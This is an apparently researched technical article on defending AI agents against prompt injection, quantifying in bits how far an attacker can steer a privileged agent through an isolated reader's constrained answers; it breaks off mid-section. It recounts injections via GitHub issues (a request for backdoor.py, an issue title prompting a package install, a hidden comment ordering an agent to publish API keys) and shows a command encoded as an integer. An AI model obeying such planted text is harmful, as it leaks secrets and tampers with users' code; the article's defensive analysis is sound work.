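# How much influence an attacker gains when an agent questions an isolated reader model many times

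## How a privileged agent questions an isolated reader

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries them out. Most useful agents have to read text that their users did not write, such as incoming mail, web pages or bug reports. The model receives this text in the same stream of words as the user's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. A stranger can therefore hide an instruction in the text, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

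Some designs divide the work between two models. A privileged agent holds the tools and never sees the untrusted text. An isolated reader sees the text but has no tools, and it answers the agent's questions by picking from short lists of permitted values. An instruction hidden in the text can't reach the tools, because the agent receives only answers such as "yes" or "option 3". But an attacker who wrote the text can still influence each answer, and the problem is to work out how much that influence adds up to over many questions.

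### Prompt injection through a public bug report

GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, lets anyone file an "issue", a public note that reports a bug or requests a change. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent asked to fix a reported bug. The report is about an insecure hash function, but it also includes a passing request for a new file called backdoor.py. The undefended model starts by creating the file.

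This has already happened to Cline, the maker of a coding assistant, which ran an agent that sorted new issues automatically. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), summarising a write-up by Adnan Khan, explains that the workflow pasted each issue's title into the prompt of a model with permission to run shell commands and write files. A title disguised as a tool error could get the model to install a package of the attacker's choosing. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly combined such an injection with a weakness in the project's build cache, obtained publishing credentials, and released an unauthorised version of Cline's package on February 17, 2026. Researchers at Novee Security found related vulnerabilities in coding tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The vendors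 issued fixes, though Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. His Privileged LLM takes instructions from the user and can call tools. His Quarantined LLM handles any text a stranger might have written, has no tools, and could in his view go rogue at any moment. From here on, these are the privileged agent and the quarantined reader. A third part, the controller, is ordinary software with no model in it. It stores data, passes messages between the two models and runs the tools.

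Willison's main rule is that the reader's raw output must never reach the privileged agent. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the reader writes the summary, the controller stores it in a variable, and the privileged agent tells the controller to display that variable without seeing its contents. Willison allows one exception, for a reader that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The privileged agent may see that output after software checks that it is exactly one of the categories.

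The exception lets the attacker's influence through, but it is hard to do without. Variables are enough for summarising an email, but they fail when the next step depends on what the text says. Jacob and colleagues point out that an agent that can learn nothing about a bug report has to guess at the bug, which is hopeless in a repository with thousands of files. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are, and shows that a planner that only passes variables around can solve only data-independent tasks. Fixing a reported bug is not data-independent, so any agent that can do it must let the report influence its actions to some degree.

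Some systems sold or tested as "dual LLM" don't follow Willison's rule. In the version in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for evaluating multi-agent systems, the reader summarises each tool result in free text, and the privileged agent reads the summary. Chi, in *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, calls this "dual-LLM cosplay", because the model writing the summary has just read the attacker's instructions, though Chi's own version still lets the reader fill "a short string slot" if the privileged agent asks for one. The analysis below concerns readers that answer from closed lists.

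### One session, from fetch to action

Archestra, a company that sells a security layer for agents, published a worked example of its design in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025). It compares the design to the board game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character through yes/no questions. The test case is a GitHub issue whose visible text mentions a small typo in the documentation. A hidden comment in the issue tells the agent to open a public issue titled "API Keys" and paste into it every secret it can reach.

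The session begins when the privileged agent fetches the issue. The software quarantines the issue's text so that only the reader can see it. The text does not enter the privileged agent's context (the running text from which a model produces its next output).

The privileged agent then writes a question and an answer set, which is the complete list of values the reader may return. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across many requests, gives an example of such a query. It consists of a small structured message with one field for the question and one for the inputs, fixed instructions for the reader to use only those inputs, and a schema that the model's interface enforces on the reply.

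The reader replies with a number that stands for one of the listed values. The software can check the number against the list. It can also prevent any other reply through constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format.

After each answer, the privileged agent judges whether it knows enough to act. If it doesn't, it writes another question, which it may base on the earlier answers (adaptive questioning). Iskhakov says the rounds repeat until the main agent "understands enough", and he gives no maximum. His example has four rounds.

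| Question | Answer set | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Does the issue contain a request? | yes, no | 2 |
| What type of request is it? | bug report, feature request, documentation change, security issue, other | 5 |
| Does it mention specific files? | yes, no | 2 |
| Is it urgent? | yes, no | 2 |

The reader answers "yes", "documentation change", "yes" and "no", and the privileged agent decides what to do from those four values alone. If the final response needs a name or identifier, the software keeps it out of the agent's context and inserts it at the end. If the questioning fails, the system asks the user. Iskhakov says this is rare but gives no figures.

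Archestra staff told a customer that the product's dual-LLM check was a setting for individual tools and was not on for all of them by default. Archestra's current documentation, *Guardrails*, describes a beta feature in which a rule engine outside the agent blocks risky calls. One way to lift a block keeps the question-and-answer idea. The agent hands a risky read to a subagent, which must reply in a strict format that the agent asked for. If the reply fits the format, the agent keeps its trusted status. This is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat a value derived from untrusted data as trusted.

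Asking the four questions in rounds lets the privileged agent pursue only the line of questioning that the issue seems to call for. It could in principle combine them into a single question with 40 possible answers (2 × 5 × 2 × 2), but it would have to write that list before it knew anything about the issue. Whether an issue mentions specific files matters for a documentation fix, but for a feature request the agent would want to ask something else. A single list that covered every possible follow-up would soon become unmanageable.

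### What the attacker controls

In the threat model used from here on, the attacker controls only the untrusted text. The attacker cannot write the questions, change an answer set, call a tool or tamper with the controller. Costa and colleagues make similar assumptions. They trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration, and assume the adversary can alter only data that tools fetch from untrusted sources.

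The harsher assumption is that the attacker controls every answer the reader gives. This is fairly plausible even though the attacker writes the text once and takes no further part in the session. The reader sees that text with every question, so an injected instruction can apply to every answer. For example, it can tell the reader to describe the issue as an urgent security problem however the question is worded, so the attacker does not need to know the questions in advance.

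A real reader would no doubt ignore some such orders, but nobody can say how many. Jacob and colleagues note that injection detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed benchmarks and then fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, goes further and treats the model that powers an agent as an untrusted component, whatever its training. This section treats only the reader as untrusted. The privileged agent may misjudge things, but it never sees the attacker's text. Treating the reader as wholly untrusted is also practical, because the resulting estimate depends on lists of answers, which a developer can count, and a cleverer injection does not change it.

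An attacker can also influence the privileged agent by lying. Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from their threat model, reasoning that a false statement does not change the task the model is working on. That is a reasonable way to define prompt injection, but it leaves out this kind of influence. If someone falsely writes that a login page is broken and customers are locked out, a reader that is working correctly will answer "yes" when asked whether the message is urgent. The privileged agent cannot tell that "yes" from one produced by a hidden instruction, and acts the same way on both.

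In the threat model for its Agentic Workflows, GitHub assumes that an adversary may take over a component and make it behave arbitrarily, but it places covert channels out of scope. These are paths that carry information although the system's policy does not intend them to. They are harder to ignore in a question-and-answer session, because a privileged agent that notices an error message or an unusual delay has learned something that is in no answer set.

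### Integrity and confidentiality

An attack on an agent can harm integrity, when the attacker steers what the agent does, and confidentiality, when secrets reach someone who should not have them. The unauthorised Cline release was a failure of integrity, though the attacker needed stolen credentials to publish it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a failure of confidentiality. Researchers at Noma Labs found that a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's agent reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

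Splitting the agent does not by itself prevent leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent whose requests pass through a monitor that may refuse them. An attacker who can see a refused request with its arguments learns about the user's private notes whenever the reader's answer depends on those notes, but an attacker who can see only which tool the monitor refused learns nothing.

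The analysis below measures integrity. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* uses the term contamination for the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. It treats contamination as the dual of the leakage of secrets, with information flowing in the opposite direction, so methods for measuring leaks can also be used here. The two quantities can differ greatly in the same attack. If a single forged "yes" leads an agent to publish a long confidential file, the attacker has steered the agent by only one yes-or-no choice, but the whole file has leaked.

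*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, divides integrity into two parts. One is the structure of the plan, meaning which calls run, in what order, and under what conditions. The other is the data that fill in the calls' arguments and determine whether the conditions are met. If the privileged agent writes its whole plan before any model reads the untrusted text, an injection cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still affect the data. Archestra's agent also gives up some of the protection for the plan's structure, because it reads the answers before deciding what to do next. The attacker can therefore use the answers to influence the next step, but only among steps that the privileged agent would itself propose.

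### Bits, transcripts and attacker influence

A bit is the amount of choice in one yes-or-no decision. If the attacker can make the reader return either "yes" or "no" to the question about urgency, the attacker has one bit of influence over that answer. A free choice among four values is two bits, because two yes-or-no decisions can single out one of four, and a choice among eight is three bits. In general, a free choice among n values is log₂ n bits, so a free choice among the five values for the type of request is about 2.32 bits.

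A transcript is the full sequence of answers and other signals that the privileged agent receives in one session. In Iskhakov's example it was yes, documentation change, yes, no. The same attacker could have arranged for yes, security issue, yes, yes. Attacker influence is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different transcripts the attacker can cause. If the agent always asks these four questions, and nothing but the answers reaches it, there are 40 possible transcripts, and

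log₂ 40 = 1 + 2.32 + 1 + 1 ≈ 5.32 bits.

Transcripts are the right thing to count because the privileged agent learns about the issue only through them. The attacker can write a practically unlimited number of issues. But apart from randomness in the model's output, two issues that produce the same transcript leave the agent in the same position, so for a given task the agent has at most 40 courses of action, and the attacker can only pick one of them. *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) set a precedent for this approach by applying channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry, to the analysis of ordinary programs.

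Influence in this sense need not be harmful. Someone who honestly reports a typo has the same 5.32 bits of influence as the author of the hidden comment, and the agent could not handle the report if the reporter had none.

The figure also depends on small choices in the answer lists. Iskhakov prints the options only for the question about the type of request, and the table above assumes only yes or no for the others. Elsewhere in the post, his sample yes/no question has a third option, "other". If all three yes/no questions had it, the number of transcripts would rise from 40 to 135, and attacker influence to about 7.1 bits. *SPA* tells its reader to return an explicit failure value, where the schema provides one, if the inputs do not settle the question. The attacker can make the reader return that value as easily as any other, so it also belongs in the answer set.

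## What a single answer can carry

### The ceiling

A reader that answers from a list of n values sorts every text an attacker could write into at most n groups, and the privileged agent learns only which group the text fell into. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, makes the same argument about programs that handle secrets. In one of his examples, a program copies the last five binary digits of a secret 32-bit number into its public output. The output has 32 possible values, so the program divides the roughly four billion possible secrets into 32 groups, and anyone who sees the output learns five bits. By the same count, an answer drawn from n values gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, which is the answer's ceiling.

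If an answer has several fields, their bits add up as they did across Iskhakov's four questions, provided the software accepts every combination of values. In Jacob and colleagues' online shopping agent, for example, the reader gives each product review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Each score has 11 possible values, or 3.46 bits, and the pair has 121, or 6.92 bits.

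The ceiling for other kinds of answer follows from the same count.

| Answer | Possible values | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One item from a list of 52 | 52 | 5.70 |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 32-bit integer | 2³² | 32 |
| Integer of any size | no limit | none |
| 64-bit floating-point number | just under 2⁶⁴ | 64 |
| The same, but only from 0 to 1 | just under 2⁶² | 62 |
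| Number from 0 to 1 with two decimal places | 101 | 6.66 |
| List of up to five items, each one of 63 | about 1.01 billion | 29.9 |
| List of any length | no limit | none |

A confidence score between 0 and 1 can carry nearly 62 bits, because the usual 64-bit floating-point format can represent nearly 2⁶² different numbers in that range. This is probably far more than a developer who asks for such a score expects. If the software rounds the score to two decimal places before the agent sees it, the maximum falls to 6.66 bits. The software should also rewrite the number in one standard form, because the agent reads text, and 0.5 and 0.50 are different texts for the same number.

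The order of items in a list can also carry information. The calendar agent in the same paper has its reader turn an email thread into a list of suggested meeting times, chosen from a fixed set of slots. The test calendars cover a week in one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., which makes 63 slots if the last one ends at five. A list of up to five slots, in any order and with repeats allowed, can carry at most 29.9 bits. If the software sorts the list and removes duplicates, the maximum drops to 22.9 bits, and the agent still has everything it needs to schedule a meeting. The reader also writes a free-text description of the meeting into a variable that the agent never reads, so the description adds nothing to the count. However, the attacker's words still end up in the user's calendar.

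An attacker's influence depends on the information that reaches the privileged agent, which can be less than what the reader returns. The shopping agent judges a product by its median review score. Suppose ordinary software computes the median and shows the agent nothing else. If four honest reviews have scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9, a fifth score from an attacker can only make the median 6, 7 or 8, so the attacker has 1.58 bits of influence instead of 3.46. If the honest scores are 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 8 whatever the attacker writes. This protection disappears once the attacker can post most of the reviews.

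### A bug-fixing handoff, field by field

Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent is a better test of how large a structured answer can get. Its reader has more freedom than the reader in Willison's pattern because it can run commands in its own copy of the code repository to look for the bug. The reader then fills in a form, which the paper calls a handoff. The privileged agent receives the handoff and starts from a clean copy of the repository, so the reader's changes to its own copy don't affect the fix.

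The handoff begins with a category for the bug and an estimate of how large the fix will be, followed by a list of suspicious regions of code. For each region, the reader gives the file's number in a sorted list of the repository's files, the first and last line, and the region's role, such as "suspected to contain the bug" or "test that likely covers the buggy behaviour". The software replaces the file's number with its path.

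Jacob and colleagues do not count bits, so the figures here are new calculations based on their schema. The paper's appendix lists 52 bug categories and 8 roles. The calculations also assume round numbers for the repository's size (4,096 files of 1,024 lines each) and the number of regions (five).

| Part of the handoff | Possible values | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 | 5.70 |
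| Scope of the fix | 3 | 1.58 |
| Role of a region | 8 | 3 |
| File | 4,096 | 12 |
| First and last line | 524,800 | 19 |
| One region (role, file and lines) | about 17 billion | 34 |
| Five regions with category and scope | about 2¹⁷⁷ | 177 |

The last line of a region can't come before the first, so a 1,024-line file allows 1,024 × 1,025 ÷ 2 = 524,800 pairs, or about 19 bits, instead of the 20 bits that two free choices would give. This count assumes that the software rejects reversed pairs and line numbers beyond the end of the file. If it accepts reversed pairs, each region's ceiling rises to 35 bits. The schema types line numbers as plain integers, so they have no ceiling unless the software checks them against the file's length.

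Most of the 177 bits come from the locations. In each region, 31 of the 34 bits identify a file and a range of lines. The bug category contributes less than six bits. A larger repository adds little, since doubling the number of files adds one bit per region and doubling the length of every file adds about two. Adding regions has a larger effect, and a handoff with ten of them would reach 347 bits. If the reader named only a file and a role for each region, five regions with the header would come to about 82 bits, but the agent would have to find the lines itself.

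The attacker can influence one more choice later on. A planner model reads the handoff, explores a clean copy of the repository and writes three possible plans for the fix. A judge model then picks the best plan and returns only its number. The judge sees the bug report and the reader's reasoning and attempted fix, so it is a second quarantined reader. A choice among three adds 1.58 bits, for a total of about 179.

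The plans are free text, but they add nothing to the total. The attacker's text can affect the planner only through the handoff, so apart from randomness in the planner's output, there can't be more sets of plans than handoffs. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) lists this among the properties that any sensible measure of leakage should have, namely that further processing of an output can't increase what it reveals about the input. Jacob and colleagues claim that an injection could not have affected the planner's result at all. That is too strong if the reader is untrusted, because an injection can decide which regions the handoff names, and the planner will write plans about those regions. Their limitations section accepts that an adversary could get the reader to produce a misleading handoff.

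### Can an integer contain a command?

Jacob and colleagues let the reader pass four data types to the agent: integers, floating-point numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. They argue that an integer "cannot be used to represent an instruction or command", because a command needs some free text.

Computers store text as numbers, so any text can be written as an integer. The Unix command for deleting files, rm, is stored as the character codes 114 and 109, which combine into the integer 114 × 256 + 109 = 29,293. The file name backdoor.py becomes a 27-digit integer. A field that accepts integers of any size can therefore hold an encoded version of any instruction.

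A weaker form of the claim still holds. An agent that finds 29,293 in a field for line numbers will look for line 29,293. To receive the hidden command, it would have to notice that the number is a code and decode it, and nothing in its instructions suggests that it should. Current models probably behave this way nearly all the time. But that is a prediction about a model's behaviour, and restricted types were used to avoid depending on such predictions. No injection succeeded against the defended agents in the paper's attack tests, but those tests don't show whether an encoded command would work, because all three injections were unencoded commands in plain English.

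To keep an attacker from spelling out a message item by item, the paper limits arrays to "some small upper bound" in length, though it doesn't give a number. This is sensible for arrays of choices from a fixed list as well as arrays of numbers, because a long enough sequence of individually harmless items can encode anything. A single integer with a thousand digits raises the same problem, and it needs its own limit because a limit on array length doesn't restrict it.

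In practice, most of the integers in the three case studies have a maximum. Review scores run from 0 to 10, a file number has to match an existing file, and the judge picks one plan out of three. The general rule that integers are safe is the weak point, because a developer could follow it and add a field with no maximum, such as an order number.

### Readers that make mistakes

The ceiling assumes that the attacker can reliably make the reader return any value on the list. In practice, the same text may produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, and a hidden instruction may work only some of the time. Information theorists call an unreliable link like this a noisy channel and describe it with a table that gives the probability of each output for each possible input.

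Suppose the question is whether a bug report is urgent. The attacker's best text for "yes" produces "yes" 90% of the time, and the best text for "no" produces "no" 90% of the time (both percentages are invented). The ceiling is still 1 bit, but two standard calculations give a lower figure.

Shannon capacity is the amount of information per use that a sender can get through reliably over a very large number of uses, if the sender chooses the inputs as well as possible. For a yes/no channel that errs equally often in both directions, it is 1 bit minus the uncertainty that the errors create. With an error rate of 10%, that uncertainty is

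0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits,

so the capacity is about 0.531 bits.

Smith's min-entropy leakage measures how much an observation improves the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin to decide which of two answers to aim for. Before seeing the reader's answer, an observer can guess the attacker's aim with probability 0.5. Min-entropy is the base-2 logarithm of one over this probability, which here is 1 bit. After seeing the answer, the observer guesses correctly with probability 0.9, which leaves log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.152 bits. The leakage is the difference, about 0.848 bits.

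Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, quotes a quicker formula from earlier work for the largest possible leakage, whatever odds the attacker uses to pick an aim. The formula adds up the highest probability with which any input can produce each answer, then takes the logarithm. In the example, this again gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.848. The 1.8 is also the factor by which the attacker gets better at steering the agent. An attacker who wants one of the two answers, picked at random, would get it half the time if the reader ignored the text, but gets it 90% of the time from the noisy reader.

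| Error rate | Shannon capacity | Largest min-entropy leakage | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.848 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.485 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the reader never errs, all three figures are equal. Smith proves that for any program without randomness, the channel capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and so is the min-entropy leakage if all inputs are equally likely. At an error rate of 50%, the reader's answer is no better than a coin toss, so the attacker has no influence over it, although counting the two possible answers still gives 1 bit.

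A reader that resists injections can still give an attacker the full 1 bit from a yes-or-no question. If a hidden instruction fails seven times out of ten, the text containing it is a poor way to get the answer it asks for. But the capacity formula uses the best text for each answer, and that text may not need an injection. A false report of an emergency, like the one about the broken login page, gets a "yes" even from a reader that works correctly, and a dull report gets a "no". Resistance to injection lowers the capacity only when no honest-looking content would produce the same answer. Mistakes by the reader lower it more reliably, but developers want to avoid them.

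### Why a security bound uses the ceiling

Shannon capacity can badly understate the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Mestel notes that it suits the limit of many uses, where errors average out, and not an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs. Issa and colleagues similarly conclude that it underestimates leakage because it measures only what an observer can reconstruct reliably. Smith gives the example of a program that keeps about seven-eighths of a secret safe by the Shannon measure, even though it reveals the entire secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise.

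Similarly, the reader in the bug-fixing example might usually ignore hidden instructions and return the same default handoff, but one time in eight return exactly the handoff the attacker asked for. Its Shannon capacity would be 177 ÷ 8, or about 22 bits, while its min-entropy leakage could reach about 174 bits. Min-entropy leakage describes the risk much better, because an attacker who succeeds chooses the whole handoff. An attacker who can file eight such reports, each handled separately, has a 66% chance that at least one works.

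Min-entropy leakage is therefore the right measure for a noisy reader, even when the adversary wants something other than an exact guess. Mestel cites a result known as the "miracle" theorem, which covers adversaries who gain from partly correct guesses or care more about some guesses than others. However they value the outcomes, seeing the output can't multiply their expected gain by more than the maximum min-entropy leakage allows.

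Nobody can measure the leakage for a real reader, because the formula needs the attacker's best text for every answer, and a tester knows only the texts they have tried. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate the leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and without limit as the rarest input becomes rarer. With 2¹⁷⁷ possible handoffs, collecting enough samples is impossible. Even for a yes/no answer, a more careful attacker may find a text that does better than any in the test set. A new version of the model will also change the error rates, and a more accurate version may increase the attacker's influence.

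Calculating the ceiling requires none of these measurements, because each probability in the formula is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most n and the leakage at most log₂ n. Costa and colleagues build the same idea into the labels their system attaches to data, so a policy can accept a yes/no value because it limits untrusted influence to 1 bit.

For large answers, the ceiling is also close to the actual leakage. If the attacker can get any handoff they choose with a probability of at least one in eight, the leakage is at most three bits below the ceiling, because log₂ 8 = 3. Even at one in a thousand, the gap is only about ten bits out of 177. The ceiling is much looser for a yes/no answer, where errors could remove most of the single bit, but a developer would have to be confident about the error rate under attack to rely on a lower figure.

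## How answers add up over a session

### The session as a tree

A session's possible transcripts are easy to count when the session is drawn as a tree. The root is the privileged agent's first question, with one branch for each value in the answer set. Each branch leads to another question with its own branches, until the agent stops asking. Each leaf represents one transcript, because the path to it from the root includes every answer the agent received. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) uses the same kind of tree for the strategy of someone who repeatedly queries a system, with queries at the nodes and replies on the branches.

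If every question has n possible answers, the first question produces n branches. Each of these leads to a question with n branches, which makes n² routes after two questions and nᵏ after k questions. Therefore

attacker influence ≤ log₂(nᵏ) = k log₂ n bits.

Each new question multiplies the number of possible transcripts by the number of answers it allows, which adds to the number of bits. The answer sets can differ in size, as in Iskhakov's example, which has 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible transcripts.

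| Session | Transcripts | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Iskhakov's four questions | 40 | 5.32 |
| Ten yes/no questions | 1,024 | 10 |
| Twenty yes/no questions | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Forty five-way questions | about 9 × 10²⁷ | 92.9 |

A free choice among the 95 printable characters used in plain English text is worth about 6.57 bits. The answers to 40 five-way questions can therefore pick out any string of 14 characters, which is long enough for a short shell command. This only illustrates the quantity, since the agent doesn't read its answers as characters. A single bug-fixing handoff of the kind described above can carry up to about 177 bits, more than 76 five-way questions can.

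Mestel proves a general version of this count for deterministic systems that two parties interact with over many rounds. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of outputs that one party can see while following a single strategy. Here that party is the privileged agent, and its strategy is its rule for choosing each question from the answers so far. Because the other party can react at every step, the ceiling would hold even if the attacker could watch the session and edit the bug report between questions, which is more than the threat model allows.

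The privileged agent is itself a language model, so it may ask different questions on two runs with the same issue. Mestel handles this randomness by treating all the agent's random choices as if they were made before the session starts. Each outcome of those choices fixes one tree, and the capacity can't exceed that of the largest tree. Suppose an agent picks at random between two different lists of questions, each with 40 possible transcripts. There are 80 transcripts in all, but the attacker can choose among only 40 in any session, because the list has already been picked at random.

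### Adaptive questioning

An adaptive agent can ask different questions at different points on the same level of the tree. With k and n fixed, the tree has the same number of levels and the same number of branches at each point, so the limit is still k log₂ n bits. The attacker can influence the next question only through earlier answers, which the count already includes.

This holds only if n is the size of the largest answer set the agent may write anywhere in the tree. Suppose the agent responds to the answer "security issue" by asking which of the repository's 4,096 files is affected. An attacker can steer the session to that question and gain 12 bits from one answer, even if every other question is yes/no. Iskhakov's agent writes its answer sets as it goes, so a developer who wants to cap the attacker's influence must have the software limit the size of those sets.

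Adaptive questioning changes how much an honest reader can convey in a given number of questions. Köpf and Basin give a small example in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, which concerns attackers who recover a secret key by observing a device, for instance by timing its responses. Their attacker has to identify one of four keys, using three observations that each split the keys into two groups.

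Bug reports can have the same structure. Suppose a bug first appeared in version 1, 2, 3 or 4 and has remained in every later version. For each of versions 1, 2 and 3, the agent may ask whether the bug was present. It starts with version 2. If the answer is yes, it asks about version 1; otherwise, it asks about version 3. The agent always finds the right version in two questions. An agent that must choose its questions in advance needs all three, because any two leave a pair of versions it can't tell apart.

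The adaptive agent's two questions allow 4 transcripts, or 2 bits, while the fixed list of three allows 8 transcripts, or 3 bits. So the adaptive agent learns just as much from an honest report and gives an attacker less room. With 64 versions the difference is much larger. An agent that halves the range each time needs six questions, with a ceiling of 6 bits, whereas a fixed list needs 63 questions and has a ceiling of 63 bits. (A single question that lists all 64 versions would also cost 6 bits.)

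Boreale and Pampaloni show that a fixed list of queries can always match an adaptive strategy if the list can be up to N times as long, where N is the number of different queries available. This puts only a weak limit on the advantage of adapting when an agent writes its own questions, because N is then enormous.

### Sessions that end early

Most agents, including Iskhakov's, don't ask a fixed number of questions. If only the earlier answers determine when the agent stops, the ceiling still holds, with k as the length of the longest possible session. Stopping early can only reduce the number of possible transcripts. For example, an agent has little reason to ask about the type of request after learning that an issue contains none. If Iskhakov's agent stopped at that point, it would have 1 + 5 × 2 × 2 = 21 possible transcripts instead of 40, and the ceiling would fall from 5.32 bits to 4.39.

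An attacker may also be able to cut a session short by other means, such as text so long that the reader runs out of time. This adds a branch to every question, on which the session simply ends. A session of up to k questions with n answers each then has

1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ

possible transcripts. For twenty yes/no questions the sum is 2,097,151, or just under 21 bits. For Iskhakov's four questions it is 1 + 2 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 73, or 6.19 bits. The extra influence is never more than one bit per session, because the sum is always less than twice nᵏ.

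Failures can give an attacker much more influence if the session continues after them. If the agent moves on to the next question when the reader times out, a timeout becomes a third possible answer to every yes/no question. Twenty questions then have 3²⁰ possible transcripts, or about 3.5 billion, and the ceiling on the attacker's influence rises from 20 bits to 31.7. Stopping at the first failure therefore limits influence better, although it lets an attacker stop the work. These counts treat all failures as identical and exclude anything the agent learns from delays or error messages.

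If nothing limits the number of rounds, the attacker's influence may have no ceiling. How quickly it grows with the limit depends on which answers keep the session going. For example, an agent might ask one question with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear", and repeat it only when the answer is "unclear". With a limit of 20 rounds there are 41 possible transcripts, or 5.36 bits. Doubling the limit to 40 rounds gives 81 transcripts, which adds only about one bit. If the agent instead asks something new after every answer, doubling the limit doubles the bits.

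Mestel proves that information flow in deterministic finite-state systems grows either with the logarithm of the running time or in direct proportion to it, and he interprets these cases as "safe" and "dangerous" respectively. An open-ended conversation with a quarantined reader is in the second group. A developer can move parts of it into the first by allowing a follow-up question after only one of the possible answers.

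### Honest readers and controlled readers

The ceiling includes combinations of answers that no honest reader would give. If the agent asks all three questions in the version example, an honest reader can produce only four transcripts, because a bug present in one version was also present in the later ones. A reader under the attacker's control can produce all eight, including one that reports the bug as present in version 1, gone in version 2 and back in version 3.

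By the chain rule of information theory, the information in a series of answers is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it. When questions overlap in content, an honest reader's later answers are partly predictable, so they add less than log₂ n bits each. But a reader the attacker controls can give inconsistent answers, so each one can add the full log₂ n bits.

With Iskhakov's questions, the attacker has nearly as much influence over an honest reader as over a controlled one, because an honest reader still describes whatever the attacker chose to write. An honest reader that finds no request in an issue can't then classify it as a bug report, a feature request, a documentation change or a security issue. This rules out 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 40 transcripts and leaves 24, or 4.58 bits.

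A controlled reader gains most from overlapping questions. In the example with 64 versions, an honest reader that answers all 63 fixed questions can produce only 64 transcripts, while a controlled reader can produce 2⁶³. Software can remove most of this gap by rejecting contradictory answers. If it rejected them in the four-version example and told the agent only that the check had failed, a controlled reader could produce five outcomes, one more than an honest reader. The check works only if the developer knows in advance which answers contradict each other, which is hard when the agent makes up its questions during the session.

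To produce a particular transcript, the attacker has to make the reader give the right answers to questions that the agent has not yet written. If the attacker can guess the questions, the hidden instruction could include a list of answers. Otherwise, it could give the reader a goal, such as choosing whichever answer makes the agent more likely to install a certain package. As a language model, the reader may be able to work out the answers itself. Current models might do this badly, but the ceiling assumes they do it perfectly.

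A session may also involve text from several strangers. If an agent asks Iskhakov's four questions about each of ten issues, the answers can carry 53.2 bits in total. If the reader sees one issue at a time, someone who wrote one issue controls only 5.32 of those bits. If the reader sees all ten together, a hidden instruction in one issue can affect the answers about the others, so that person may control all 53.2 bits. A developer can avoid this by starting a fresh reader for each issue.

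### Asking the same question again

Each repeat of an important question adds a level to the tree, even if repeating it seems prudent. Asking a yes/no question three times gives eight possible transcripts instead of two, so the ceiling rises from 1 bit to 3 bits.

Repeating the question verifies very little, because the same text, including any hidden instruction, controls all three answers. Sending the question to a different model can help if that model ignores instructions that the first one follows, but a false claim in the text will mislead both.

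Repeating a question reduces accidental errors. If the reader from the earlier example, which errs 10% of the time, makes its errors independently, a majority vote of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If ordinary software counts the votes and passes on only the result, the ceiling stays at 1 bit. But the vote also makes the reader more reliable for an attacker. With the same two texts as before, the min-entropy leakage rises from 0.848 bits to log₂(2 × 0.972) ≈ 0.959 bits.

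The software could instead ask the question twice and end the session if the answers differ. There are then three possible outcomes (two yeses, two noes, or a stopped session), so the ceiling is 1.58 bits. That is less than the 2 bits of two visible answers but more than the 1 bit of a single question. An attacker who wants a "yes" still gets one by making the reader answer "yes" both times.

A real check has to use information that the attacker didn't write. If an issue claims that the login page is broken, the privileged agent can try to load the page. If the reader names a file as the cause of a crash, the agent can run the tests for that file. The results of these checks also appear in the agent's context, but the attacker can't choose them, so they don't add to the attacker's influence.

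### Type labels in FIDES

FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues describe, has a formal rule for accepting small answers from untrusted text. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces, the result gets the join of their labels, the lowest label that ranks at or above both. For example, joining "trusted" with "untrusted" gives "untrusted". These labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join.

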